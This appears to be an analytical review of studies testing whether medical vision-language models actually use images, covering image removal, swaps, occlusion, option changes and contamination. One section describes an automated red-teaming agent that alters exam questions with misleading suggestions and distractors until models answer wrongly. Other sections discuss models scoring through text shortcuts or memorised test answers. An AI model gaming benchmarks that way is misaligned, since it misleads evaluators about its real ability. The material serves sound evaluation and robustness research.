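Replacing the image can also give a different result from omitting it. With no X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined all 1,852 questions that Lotfinia and colleagues asked about whether a finding was present. Given random visual noise instead, it answered more than half of them, always with No. Given a photograph of a cat, it declined most of them, usually replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers with no image, but at most 41.3% with noise, because it then answered No to every question.

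*PSF-Med* (2026), a study of how medical models react to rewording, compared a plain white image with an image of noise and found results within 2% of each other. That agreement doesn't extend to leaving the image out. The study also measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without the real image, which is different from accuracy. MedGemma-27B did so 84% to 89% of the time. Frequent agreement suggests reliance on the text, but the answers will also match if the model reads the image correctly and the text happens to point to the same answer.

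### A text-only model trained on ReXVQA

The experiments described so far tested existing models without images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to do as well as possible without images on ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-ray questions.

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 X-ray studies from four US health systems. GPT-4o wrote the questions and options from the radiologists' reports, without access to the X-rays. MedGemma, the best of the eight multimodal models tested, scored 83.24%. On a random sample of 200 cases, it scored 83.84%, against 77.27% for the best of three radiology residents. Pal and colleagues called this a milestone at which AI exceeded expert human evaluation.

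Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100,000 questions from the benchmark's public training set, with the images removed. The model learns to use any regular link between a question's wording and its correct option, because doing so reduces its error during training. On test questions it had not seen, it scored higher than every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the human average by more than 10%. Asadi and colleagues describe the human group as radiologists, but the readers in the benchmark's own study were residents, who are still in specialist training.

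It is not known which patterns the model used. It may have exploited the questions about absent findings, which make up 36.5% of the benchmark. Radiologists routinely report that there is no collapsed lung or fluid, so these findings may be the correct answer far more often than others. GPT-4o may also word correct and incorrect options differently, and 100,000 examples would be enough to reveal the difference.

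To check the benchmark's quality, Pal and colleagues had experts compare 200 questions with the X-rays and found one mismatch. That comparison can show that the X-ray agrees with the answer, but not that the X-ray is needed to find the answer. None of their seven automatic checks tested whether a model could answer from the text alone.

The experiment shows that a model can score very high on ReXVQA without using the image, but not that MedGemma or any other multimodal model did so. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same type, which gave it an advantage over the residents and over any multimodal model without that training. MedGemma may have read the X-rays well, but its accuracy on this benchmark can't prove that.

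### Possible sources of success without the image

Five explanations could account for these results, and each needs a different experiment.

**Disease frequency** is the easiest to rule out. For each of 13 findings, Lotfinia and colleagues included 50 X-rays that showed it and 50 that did not, and asked the same question about all of them. A model that receives only the text can't distinguish the two groups, so knowing how common the finding is, or anything else about medicine, can't raise its balanced accuracy above 50%.

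Clinical history probably explains much of the performance on JAMA, where the models kept nearly all of their accuracy without the images. The much larger losses on NEJM fit this explanation, but the two quizzes also differ in their images, options and difficulty. Deleting the history from each JAMA question while keeping the options the same would be a more informative test. If accuracy then collapsed, the models must have been getting the answers from the history.

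Doctors use the history too, so high text-only accuracy on such questions is not evidence of faulty reasoning. To judge whether the models rely too much on the text, researchers would need to know how well doctors answer the same questions without the images. Neither Asadi and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report this. The clinicians in Gu and colleagues' preprint judged whether questions needed an image, which is different from trying to answer them without one.

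A model should point out that the image is missing, even when it can infer the likely answer. A doctor who suspects a collapsed lung would ask for the X-ray before inserting a drain. Benchmark prompts that require exactly one option don't let a model report a missing image, so text-only accuracy is a poor guide to what it would do if an image failed to upload in a clinic.

**Cues in the answer options** may explain why models succeed on questions that give no patient history, such as the dermatomyositis item. A journal that publishes striking photographs is more likely to choose a disease with a recognisable rash than one that rarely shows on the skin. A model could use that tendency even if the question was not in its training data.

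**Patterns left by automatic question writing** most likely explain the ReXVQA result. The text-only model is unlikely to have memorised the test answers, because the test questions were new to it and its developers had released the base model about nine months before the benchmark appeared. The same method would work on any benchmark with a large public training set.

Contamination is harder to test for in other models, because their developers rarely disclose the training data. Asadi and colleagues found indirect evidence of it in Gemini 3 Pro, which answered more MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without images when the prompt named the benchmark. They infer that the model had learned the benchmark's patterns from training data that included leaked test questions. The name itself may also have helped, since "MicroVQA" suggests that the missing picture is from a microscope.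 An invented name that gave the same hint would have been a useful control. The prompts in the main experiment all named the benchmark, so the mirage scores already include any such help.

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tested for contamination more directly in open models. The file for a public dataset lists its questions in a fixed order. A model that was not trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than a random one. The study therefore compared each model's probability for the released order with its probabilities for 10,000 random reorderings.

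Xu and colleagues tested four models on VQA-RAD, and none significantly favoured the released order of the questions. On a sample of 4,999 questions from a public copy of OmniMedVQA, all five models tested did. BLIP-2, an older model without medical training that served as a control, did not favour the released order on the same questions, so an oddity in the ordering is a less likely explanation. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, one model favoured the released order, but so did BLIP-2. Xu and colleagues attribute that result to the file grouping questions by slide.

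Two other common detection methods failed the same control. One identifies questions that are unusually easy for a model compared with other models, and the other identifies questions that are easy for several models. On SLAKE, another set of radiology questions, both methods flagged BLIP-2 as strongly as they flagged the models that might have seen the data. Xu and colleagues advise against using either method alone.

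The clean result for VQA-RAD makes contamination a less likely reason for high text-only accuracy on that benchmark, but doesn't rule it out. The order test can detect only whether a model remembers the released file. A model could have learned from MedPix, the online source of VQA-RAD's images, without seeing the questions in order. The test also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to whole passages of text, which developers of closed models generally don't provide. A positive result shows only that a model has probably seen the file, not how many answers it remembers.

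The NEJM and JAMA quizzes have been online for years and may be in GPT-5's training data, which are not public. Without the images, GPT-5 correctly answered 66 of the 175 questions that supposedly need one. It may have memorized some of the answers and inferred others from the options, since removing the image prevents neither.

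## Tests that change the answer options

Without the image, GPT-5 could still use the answer options. Gu and colleagues changed those options on the same 175 NEJM questions, which clinicians had judged to need the image, and ran each version with and without the images. In their third stress test, they shuffled the options. In the fourth, they replaced some or all of the distractors, or replaced one with the word "Unknown".

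### Reordering the options

Shuffling changes only the letter next to each diagnosis, so a model that can identify the correct diagnosis should still choose it under its new letter. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 175, calculated from the percentages in the 2025 preprint.

| Model | Text only, original order | Text only, reordered | With images, original order | With images, reordered |
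|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 56 | 116 | 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 58 | 118 | 123 |
| OpenAI o3 | 66 | 55 | 108 | 112 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 59 | 59 | 103 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1 | 81 | 82 |

GPT-5's score fell from 37.71% to 32.00% without the images and rose from 66.28% to 70.85% with them. Gu and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of reliance on the format or position of the answers. They describe the results with images as stable or slightly improved, and suggest that models use the image more when text cues are weaker.

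These changes are small for a set of 175 questions. A score of *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which measures how much the score would typically vary between samples of similar questions. For GPT-5's text-only score, this is √(0.377 × 0.623/175), or about 3.7 percentage points. If the two orders had used separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 5 points. GPT-5's fall of 5.7 points is 1.1 times that and its rise of 4.6 points is 0.9 times, both below the ratio of about two that researchers usually look for.

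Both orders used the same questions, which can make the comparison more precise. McNemar's test, the usual method for paired results, compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. If GPT-5 lost 15 correct answers and gained five, luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it lost 25 and gained 15, luck would do so about 15% of the time. The net loss is ten in both cases, and the preprint's tables give only the totals, so the test can't be run from them. Without the image, a model has to guess on many questions, so a good number of answers probably changed in each direction.

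The preprint shows three of the questions without their images, with the answer options in both orders. GPT-4o mostly refused to answer, but the other models chose the same diagnosis in both orders in 10 of 12 comparisons. For instance, GPT-5 still chose dermatomyositis after that option moved from B to E. The two exceptions were on a question about a brain malformation, where GPT-5 changed from wrong to right and o3 from right to wrong. Three hand-picked questions can't settle the matter, but the models seem to have followed the content of the options rather than their position.

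Gu and colleagues therefore can't treat GPT-5's fall as evidence of a shortcut and its rise as noise. If a change of ten questions is enough to reveal a position shortcut, a change of eight is nearly enough to show that shuffling helps a model that has the image. Their explanation for the rise also doesn't fit o4-mini, which did worse after the shuffle with the images and the same without them. The best argument for a real effect is that, without the images, three of the four models that usually answered got 7 to 11 fewer questions right after the shuffle. But all of them answered the same 175 questions, so their results are not independent.

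A position shortcut also works only if an option's position gives some information about whether it is correct. In all four NEJM questions that the preprint reproduces, the options are in alphabetical order. If the whole quiz follows that rule, the question writers had no chance to favour a letter, and any real drop in score after reordering would more likely come from a model's memory of the published list or its own preference for certain letters. Running each question in five rotated orders, so that the correct answer takes every position once, would reveal a letter preference. Repeating the original order several times would show how much the score varies between identical runs.

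### Replacing the distractors

In the fourth test, Gu and colleagues kept the correct answer and replaced one, two, three or all four distractors with options from other questions. The table gives accuracies as percentages.

| Model | Images | Original options | One replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced | Four replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 37.7 | 33.1 | 29.2 | 24.3 | 20.0 |
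| GPT-5 | Yes | 66.3 | 69.7 | 73.7 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 37.1 | 38.9 | 35.4 | 26.9 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 67.4 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 82.3 | 92.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | No | 37.7 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 21.1 | 20.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 61.7 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 89.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | No | 33.7 | 36.6 | 32.6 | 24.6 | 17.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | Yes | 58.9 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 85.1 |

Sampling error can't explain these changes. With all four distractors replaced, GPT-5 lost 31 correct answers without the images and gained 43 with them.

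Without the images, all four models ended at or just below the 20% chance level. The original distractors, though chosen to mislead, must therefore have been helping them. The dermatomyositis question suggests how this can happen. The writer of such a question starts from the answer and looks for diseases that a reader might confuse with it. Dermatomyositis causes a purplish rash on the eyelids and knuckles, often made worse by sunlight. Among the distractors, porphyria can also damage skin exposed to the sun, lichen planus produces purplish bumps, carcinoid syndrome reddens the face, and endocarditis can leave spots on the hands. Each distractor resembles dermatomyositis in some way, but the distractors have less in common with one another. A model can therefore do well by choosing the disease that resembles the other options most, even when the question is only "What is the diagnosis?"

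Suppose the options are instead dermatomyositis, Chiari I malformation (the brain condition from the earlier question), diverticulosis of the colon, empyema (pus around the lung) and kidney stones. These diseases affect different parts of the body, so a model without the photograph has little basis for choosing among them. A model that can detect the rash in the photograph can reject every option except dermatomyositis.

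The experiment doesn't establish this account, though it is plausible. Gu and colleagues attribute the fall to "shallow lexical patterns", but memorisation could also produce it. All four reproduced questions have the same wording, so the list of options may be the only thing that identifies a question when the image is missing. A model that had memorised the published answers might therefore succeed with the original list and fail with a new one. To separate the two explanations, clinicians could write new distractors that resemble the answer as closely as the old ones did. Accuracy would stay above chance if the model infers the answer from resemblance, but not if it relies on having memorised the published list.

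When all four distractors were replaced, GPT-5 scored 90.9% with the images and 20.0% without them. The questions and options were the same in both conditions, so the 71-point difference comes from the images. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 uses images, at least to reject options unrelated to them. GPT-4o also improved, from 46.3% with the original distractors to 84.0% with the new ones.

Gu and colleagues suggest that visual grounding becomes more influential once the shortcuts are weaker, though their combined robustness score counts the same improvement as fragility. A simpler explanation is that the questions became easier. A model can reject a brain malformation just by recognising that the picture shows skin, without having to tell dermatomyositis from lichen planus, which is the hard part of the original question. Gu and colleagues call the replacements "plausible alternatives"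 in a note to the preprint's table, but scores of 85% to 93% suggest that most were easy to reject. Replacements matched to the body part and type of image would show how much of the gain depends on recognising the disease.

### Adding an "Unknown" option

Gu and colleagues also replaced a single distractor with the word "Unknown". They write that this raised accuracy for every model, but the table in their preprint shows a gain for only four of the five. Without the images, o3's accuracy fell from 37.71% to 34.28%, or six fewer correct answers. GPT-5 answered nine more questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini 15 more each, and GPT-4o two more.

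The preprint suggests that models may be exploiting "pattern-based elimination heuristics", but simple arithmetic predicts gains of about this size. If a model never chooses "Unknown", replacing a distractor with it reduces the question from five options to four. Without the images, GPT-5 gave 109 wrong answers, or about 27 for each distractor. If it never chose "Unknown" and spread those 27 answers over the remaining diagnoses in proportion to how often it had chosen them before, about 12 would go to the correct answer, for a total of 78. The actual total was 75. With the images, the same calculation predicts 127 correct answers, and GPT-5 gave about 126.

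A model without the image should choose "Unknown", which the preprint's appendix marks as the correct answer in its examples. The accuracy table instead counts the original diagnosis as correct, so by the appendix's standard, the improvement without images is a rise in wrong answers. In the three examples shown, GPT-4o chose "Unknown" once and refused to answer twice. None of the other four models chose "Unknown".

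### "None of the other answers"

Changing the options can also test models on questions without images. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of written questions in the style of medical exams. They replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that was now the right choice, and 68 questions formed the final test set. Six models answered both versions of each question, with instructions to reason step by step.

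| Model | Correct, original (of 68) | Correct, modified (of 68) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

The paper has some reporting errors. Its text and table assign the losses of 18, 23 and 25 to different models. The table is probably right, because its losses match its own counts before and after the change. The endpoints of the published 95% confidence intervals also correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 74 instead of 68. DeepSeek-R1's interval, for example, is 2.70% to 18.92%, or 2/74 to 14/74.

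Bedi and colleagues report that even DeepSeek-R1's net loss of six answers was statistically significant by McNemar's test. Under the exact version of the test, a net loss of six is significant at the usual 5% level only if no answer changed from wrong to right. Seven losses and one gain would give a p-value of 7%. The losses of 18 or more are too large for such gains to affect their significance.

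Bedi and colleagues are only partly right to argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is unchanged. The patient, the medical facts and the remaining options are the same, but in the original question a model can choose the best option listed, whereas in the modified version it must rule out all of them, including those that would be acceptable second choices. Only 68 of the 100 questions made it into the test set, which suggests how difficult this judgement can be.

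A model might also fail because it has learned that "none of the above" is seldom the right answer in examinations, which is a different shortcut from recognising a memorised answer. A useful control would replace a wrong option with the phrase and keep the correct one. If accuracy did not fall, the phrase itself would be an unlikely cause of the losses. Doctors' scores on the 68 modified questions would also help, since people may find them harder too.

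The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. All six models were prompted to reason step by step, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the difference. These two may check each option more thoroughly, but two models are too few to establish that.

### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system fail. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) automated the search with an AI agent that rewrites questions until the tested model gets them wrong. The robustness part of the audit covered 16 models and also began with MedQA.

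The first change replaced the usual statement that only one option is correct with one saying that more than one could be correct. The models' median score fell from 86% to 80%. Four models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, still scored above 90%, but Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 lost more than 35%. The new instruction stayed in place for the rest of the test.

Pan and colleagues then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and gave the agent six ways to alter them. It could negate an answer, invert the question, add distractors, add a distracting story, add a misleading suggestion or introduce a physiological impossibility. The agent had up to five rounds per question. After each round, it read the model's reply and could switch methods or combine several.

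The agent overturned 94% of the initially correct answers, a figure that the paper reports as a mean in one place and a median in another. The most resistant model, o4-mini, still failed on 69%. In a second test, on 192 open-ended health questions, the agent used three of its methods on the six best models and succeeded 76% of the time on average.

The 94% is the share of questions on which at least one of several attempts succeeded, not the error rate on altered questions. Each attempt could also build on what the agent had learned from the last. If a model failed 43% of the time in each of five independent rounds, the agent would overturn 94% of its answers. Most of the models failed within three rounds, which would require a failure rate of about 61% per round, still a poor result but far below 94%. The design also leaves out questions that a model first got wrong, so it can't count answers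 that change from wrong to right.

Adding a distracting story to a question doesn't change the patient's diagnosis, so a robust model should keep its answer. Inverting the question keeps the patient the same but changes which option is correct, so a model that repeats its first answer will fail. That failure may come from memorising the answer or misreading the question. Both would be worrying in a clinic, but neither shows that irrelevant details change the model's answer. The agent also works without human intervention, so a model may be marked wrong on a question that has no defensible answer. Pan and colleagues validated their framework against board-certified clinicians, which reduces that risk.

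*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review from May 2026, warns that robustness tests can be clinically unrealistic, partly because their datasets don't always match routine records in structure and completeness. Many patients and doctors make typing errors, but few would write an inverted examination question.

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested errors of that kind by giving three language models text with misspellings, words replaced by others that sound alike, or deleted words. The models classified the sentiment of short messages, identified the type of disease in medical abstracts and answered questions about clinical notes. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 combinations of model, task and error. Unsurprisingly, deleting words did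 the most harm, since it can remove information that the answer depends on.

These results are better than the red-teaming figures suggest, but performance still fell by more than 5% in the other 119 combinations, and Joshi classed 15 of those falls as catastrophic. Some inputs also had far more errors than ordinary typing, with error rates set as high as 50% of characters. The models and tasks differ from those in the other two studies, so the gap between the results can't be attributed to the type of change alone.

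## Tests that swap or cover the image

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one, so removing the image can't show whether its answer with the image present depended on it. The result also depends on how the model handles a missing or unusable image, since some models decline to answer and others answer No to every question.

Swapping the image avoids these problems. The question stays the same, and the model still gets a medical image, but a different one. In the invented question, for example, a normal X-ray could replace the one showing the tall young man's collapsed lung. Any change in the answer must then come from the image, apart from random variation between runs. If the new image calls for a different answer but the model's answer stays the same, the model either missed the evidence in the image or gave more weight to the text.

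### Paired tests before 2026

Two benchmarks from 2025 use pairs of images or questions to detect models that answer without using the image. *MediConfusion*, by Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, asks the same two-option question about two images that have different correct answers. AI models tend to confuse the paired images, but doctors can easily tell them apart. *Worse than Random?*, by Yan, He and colleagues, introduced ProbMed, which keeps the image the same and pairs each question with one about something the image doesn't show. Lotfinia and colleagues cite both benchmarks as tests on which leading systems scored below chance.

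*MediConfusion* gives a model credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing succeeds on 25% of pairs, while a model that always gives the same answer to both images succeeds on none. A score below 25% therefore suggests that the model often fails to distinguish the two images. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model's individual answers are less accurate than guesses. The pairs were designed to be difficult for AI models, so the scores also don't show how often a model would confuse two ordinary patients.

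### NEJM questions with a replacement image

In their fifth stress test, Gu and colleagues selected 40 NEJM questions whose answers are closely tied to visual features. They kept the question and options but replaced each image with one that fits a distractor, which made that distractor the correct answer. The table gives accuracies (%) from the 2025 preprint.

| Model | Original image | Replacement image | Change (points) |
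|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 51.7 | −31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8 | 47.5 | −33.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 76.7 | 52.5 | −24.2 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 71.7 | 37.5 | −34.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 41.7 | +5.0 |

Seven of these ten accuracies don't match a whole number of correct answers out of 40, but all ten match one out of 120. GPT-5's scores, for example, correspond to 100 and 62 correct answers. The preprint's appendix shows three replacement images for each of three questions, so the test probably used 40 questions with three replacements each. Those 120 answers are less informative than answers to 120 separate questions would be.

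With the new images, GPT-5 chose the one option out of five that fitted the picture in 62 of 120 cases. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned links between pictures and answers, and write that they "fail to revise predictions" when the image changes, but the scores don't support that description. If GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have kept the original diagnosis, which was now wrong, 83.3% of the time. Its remaining answers could have matched the new correct answers at most 5.6% of the time, or in about 7 of 120 cases, because each question had three replacements with three different correct answers.

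The appendix also lists each model's answer to nine of the swaps. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini had all answered the three original questions correctly. Of their 36 answers after the swaps, 17 were correct, 10 gave a new wrong diagnosis and only nine repeated the original diagnosis. When an image of a cerebral aneurysm replaced the picture of a Chiari malformation, all five models chose Paget disease, a bone disorder. They had evidently responded to the new image, but because they all made the same mistake, the image may not have shown an aneurysm clearly. Nine hand-picked swaps are too few to estimate how often each kind of error occurs.

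The replacements may have been harder to interpret. NEJM's editors choose images that illustrate a diagnosis well, whereas Gu and colleagues used Google Image Search to find pictures that resembled the original but showed another disease. They checked that each picture matched its label, and they acknowledge that the swap may have changed the difficulty. They don't report how well doctors did on the new images.

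GPT-4o's result is the best evidence against this explanation, because harder pictures should have lowered its score too, and instead it gave six more correct answers. But GPT-4o had done poorly on the original pictures, so its score had much less room to fall. The stronger models may also have memorized the published NEJM pictures, in which case their original scores overstated how well they read unfamiliar ones.

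Testing GPT-5 on new photographs of the original disease would help to separate these possibilities. If its accuracy also fell to about 50% on those, the cause would be unfamiliar or less typical pictures, since the correct answer would not have changed. If it stayed near 83%, the cause would be difficulty in switching to a new answer.

The preprint's robustness score counts only drops in accuracy, which makes the result harder to interpret. GPT-4o's accuracy rose, so it gets a perfect score of 1 on this test. GPT-5 gets 0.68, although it identified the new disease more often than GPT-4o did.

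### Swapping X-rays with the same or the opposite label

Lotfinia and colleagues included the missing comparison in their study of chest X-rays. They tested eight open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download. Five take images and text, and two are controls that received only the question. The eighth, RAD-DINO, is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding, and it receives only the X-ray.

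The main results come from the 1,852 questions, out of 2,548, that ask whether a finding is present. Each X-ray has a label for that finding, either present or absent. In a same-label swap, another patient's X-ray with the same label replaces the original, so the correct answer stays the same. In an opposite-label swap, the new X-ray has the other label, so the correct answer changes. Three rates summarise what happens to the answers that a system got right with the original X-ray:

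- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after an opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), the extra changes that occur when the label changes too.

Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model from Google, had a UAR of 77.7% and an OFR of 53.6%. Out of every 100 correct answers, about 78 stayed the same after the same-label swap, as they should have, and 22 changed. After the opposite-label swap, about 54 changed, as they should have, and the other 46 stayed the same and were therefore wrong. The SSP is 53.6 − (100 − 77.7), or 31.3 points. The published figure is 30.9 because it uses only the questions that Gemma answered with all three X-rays.

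An OFR of 53.6% means little by itself. A system that answered by coin toss would change half of its answers after either swap, giving an OFR of 50% and an SSP of zero. Gemma differs from a coin toss because it changed far fewer answers when the label stayed the same. With only two answers to choose from, each changed answer after an opposite-label swap is also the correct one for the new X-ray. Gemma was therefore right about 66% of the time on the replacement X-rays, the average of 77.7% and 53.6%.

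| System | Input | UAR (%) | OFR (%) | SSP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Image only | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and text | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and text | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and text | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and text | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
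| MedGemma-27B-text | Text only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Text only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first four systems used the image. Their SSPs are well above zero, and the 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered Yes to every question whichever X-ray it received, so it did no better on this test than the systems without an image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when it didn't, so its answers changed with the image regardless of the finding.

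Those two failures may partly reflect how the researchers ran the models. They used a compressed 4-bit release of Mistral and a converted release of LLaVA-Med, and did not compare either with its original implementation. Both results hold for the versions tested, but other releases of the same models might behave differently.

Among the systems that used the image, results varied widely by finding. They changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. On atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, three of the four systems changed at most 5.7%. A system can use the image for one disease and give nearly the same answer every time for another, so an average over 13 findings is a poor guide to its performance on any one of them.

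The replacement X-rays matched the originals only on the label for the finding in question, so the answers could have depended on other differences, such as a chest drain, which is more likely to appear on an X-ray with a collapsed lung. To check whether the angle of the X-ray was also a cue, Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the analysis on 680 questions where all three X-rays had the same view. On these questions, the SSPs of the systems that used the image were 16.1 to 33.5 points, lower than before but still clearly positive. The study did not match X-rays on drains or accompanying diseases, so these remain possible cues.

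Every system fell into the same group as before on 1,380 questions about X-rays from a second hospital, taken from Stanford's CheXpert collection. The SSPs of the four systems that used the image ranged from 26.3 to 51.5 points, and Mistral's was 0.8.

The systems remained inaccurate even when they used the image. On 1,976 questions whose answers depend on the X-ray, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 63.4%. On the questions both models answered, Gemma scored 10.4 points higher than the text-only MedGemma. Qwen's advantage was 7.7 points and the smaller MedGemma's was 4.6. Some of these questions asked whether a sentence from a report was accurate. Across all questions of this type, Gemma and Qwen beat the text-only model by about 29 points in ordinary accuracy but by less than one point in balanced accuracy. Most of the sentences contained an error, so the larger gap probably arose because Gemma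 and Qwen tended to answer No.

### Covering the region that shows the disease

A swap can show that an answer depends on the image, but not which part of the image matters. For 452 of the X-rays, radiologists had drawn a box around the evidence for the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out that box and counted how many correct answers changed.

Black rectangles are unusual on X-rays, so one could change a model's answer wherever it is placed. For comparison, the researchers put a rectangle of the same size in the corner farthest from the finding or, in another version, at a matching position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed.

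| System | Marked region covered | Corner covered | Matching position covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

Covering the marked region changed more answers than covering another region, so the systems got some of their information from the right place. The comparison with the corner overstates the effect, since a corner may contain no part of the lungs. Covering the marked region changed 18 to 20 percentage points more of MedGemma's and Gemma's answers than covering the matching position did, but only four points more of Qwen's.

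RAD-DINO had the highest SSP in the swap test and the smallest response to covering. Using evidence outside the covered box could explain both results. Fluid in the lungs often affects both sides of the chest, and in 176 of the 452 questions the finding had more than one box but only one was covered. RAD-DINO may equally be relying on a drain or another accompanying sign. A low rate in the covering test is therefore only weak evidence that a system ignores the disease, and it doesn't suggest that the system ignores the image.

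Two radiologists reviewed 120 of the boxes. One judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did. For pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), each radiologist accepted at most one box in any sample.

The systems that used the image were less confident, on average, in answers that depended on the marked region. Qwen's average confidence was 82.3% on correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 93.5% on correct answers that didn't. A hospital therefore could not use high confidence as a sign that a model had found the lesion.

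### Comparison with radiologists

Two radiologists, with eight and ten years of experience, read 200 of the X-rays and answered the same questions as the systems. Half of the X-rays showed the finding. The radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the eight systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%.

Much of the gap came from false alarms. The four systems that used the image detected the finding about as often as the radiologists did, but they also answered Yes on 40% to 49% of the X-rays without it. The radiologists saw the X-rays at 512 × 512 pixels and the systems at 224 × 224, so the comparison was not entirely even. The radiologists also agreed with each other on only 81% of the X-rays, so some of their apparent errors may come from doubtful labels.

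The choice of cases can easily reverse such a comparison, as a second set of 80 X-rays shows. The finding was present in every X-ray, and the set was deliberately rich in cases that AI models had answered wrongly. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. The text-only MedGemma scored 83.8% without the X-rays, and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering Yes. If reported alone, these results could be used to claim that a system that ignores the image outperforms radiologists.

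The radiologists also read the 100 X-rays that had a finding with a black rectangle covering the marked region. Of their correct answers, one radiologist changed 38.4% and the other 13.3%. The multimodal systems that used the image fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%. A competent reader need not change every answer, because the rest of the X-ray often contains evidence, which the researchers had asked the radiologists to use. On the X-rays where one of the radiologists had judged the marked region accurate, the two radiologists changed more of their answers, 62.2% and 24.4%, while the multimodal systems changed 18.9% to 35.9%.

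### Training models on look-alike images

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could teach a model not to give the same answer to different images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and called the result CORAL.

The method uses hard negatives, which are images that look like the original but have a different correct answer. For each training question, CLIP, an image-comparison model, found the most similar image whose recorded answer differed. The model being trained then answered the question with each image. It received one point if its answer to the original was correct and half a point if its two answers differed, for a maximum of 1.5 points.

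This reward credits any change of answer, whether or not the new answer fits the new picture, so a wrong answer that changes to another wrong answer still gets half a point. The recorded answer to the second picture may also belong to a different question, in which case the original answer could be right for both pictures. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00 after rounding and may be the same picture used in two questions. If so, the model should give the same answer twice, but the reward encourages it to change its answer.

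Zafar and colleagues tested the model on 400 questions before and after training, with 100 questions each from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. For the shuffled condition, they cut each image into small squares and rearranged them.

| Measure (% of questions) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the real image | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Correct with a shuffled image | 43.8 | 46.8 |
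| Correct with a blank image | 43.5 | 51.0 |
| Correct with no image | 34.5 | 50.8 |
| Same answer with the real and shuffled images | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Wrong with the real image but correct with the shuffled one | 14.0 | 6.0 |

Accuracy rose by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). But the model became much better at answering without the image, and its answers changed less often when the image was scrambled. Zafar and colleagues report the second result as unfavourable and call the method an incomplete remedy.

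They give more weight to the last row, which they call the visual hallucination rate. Its fall from 14.0% to 6.0% is hard to interpret, because a model that ignored images would give the same answer both times and get a perfect score of zero. Part of the fall must come from the trained model changing its answers less often, but there was also some real improvement. Among the answers that changed, the share that were wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one fell from 29% before training to 20% after.

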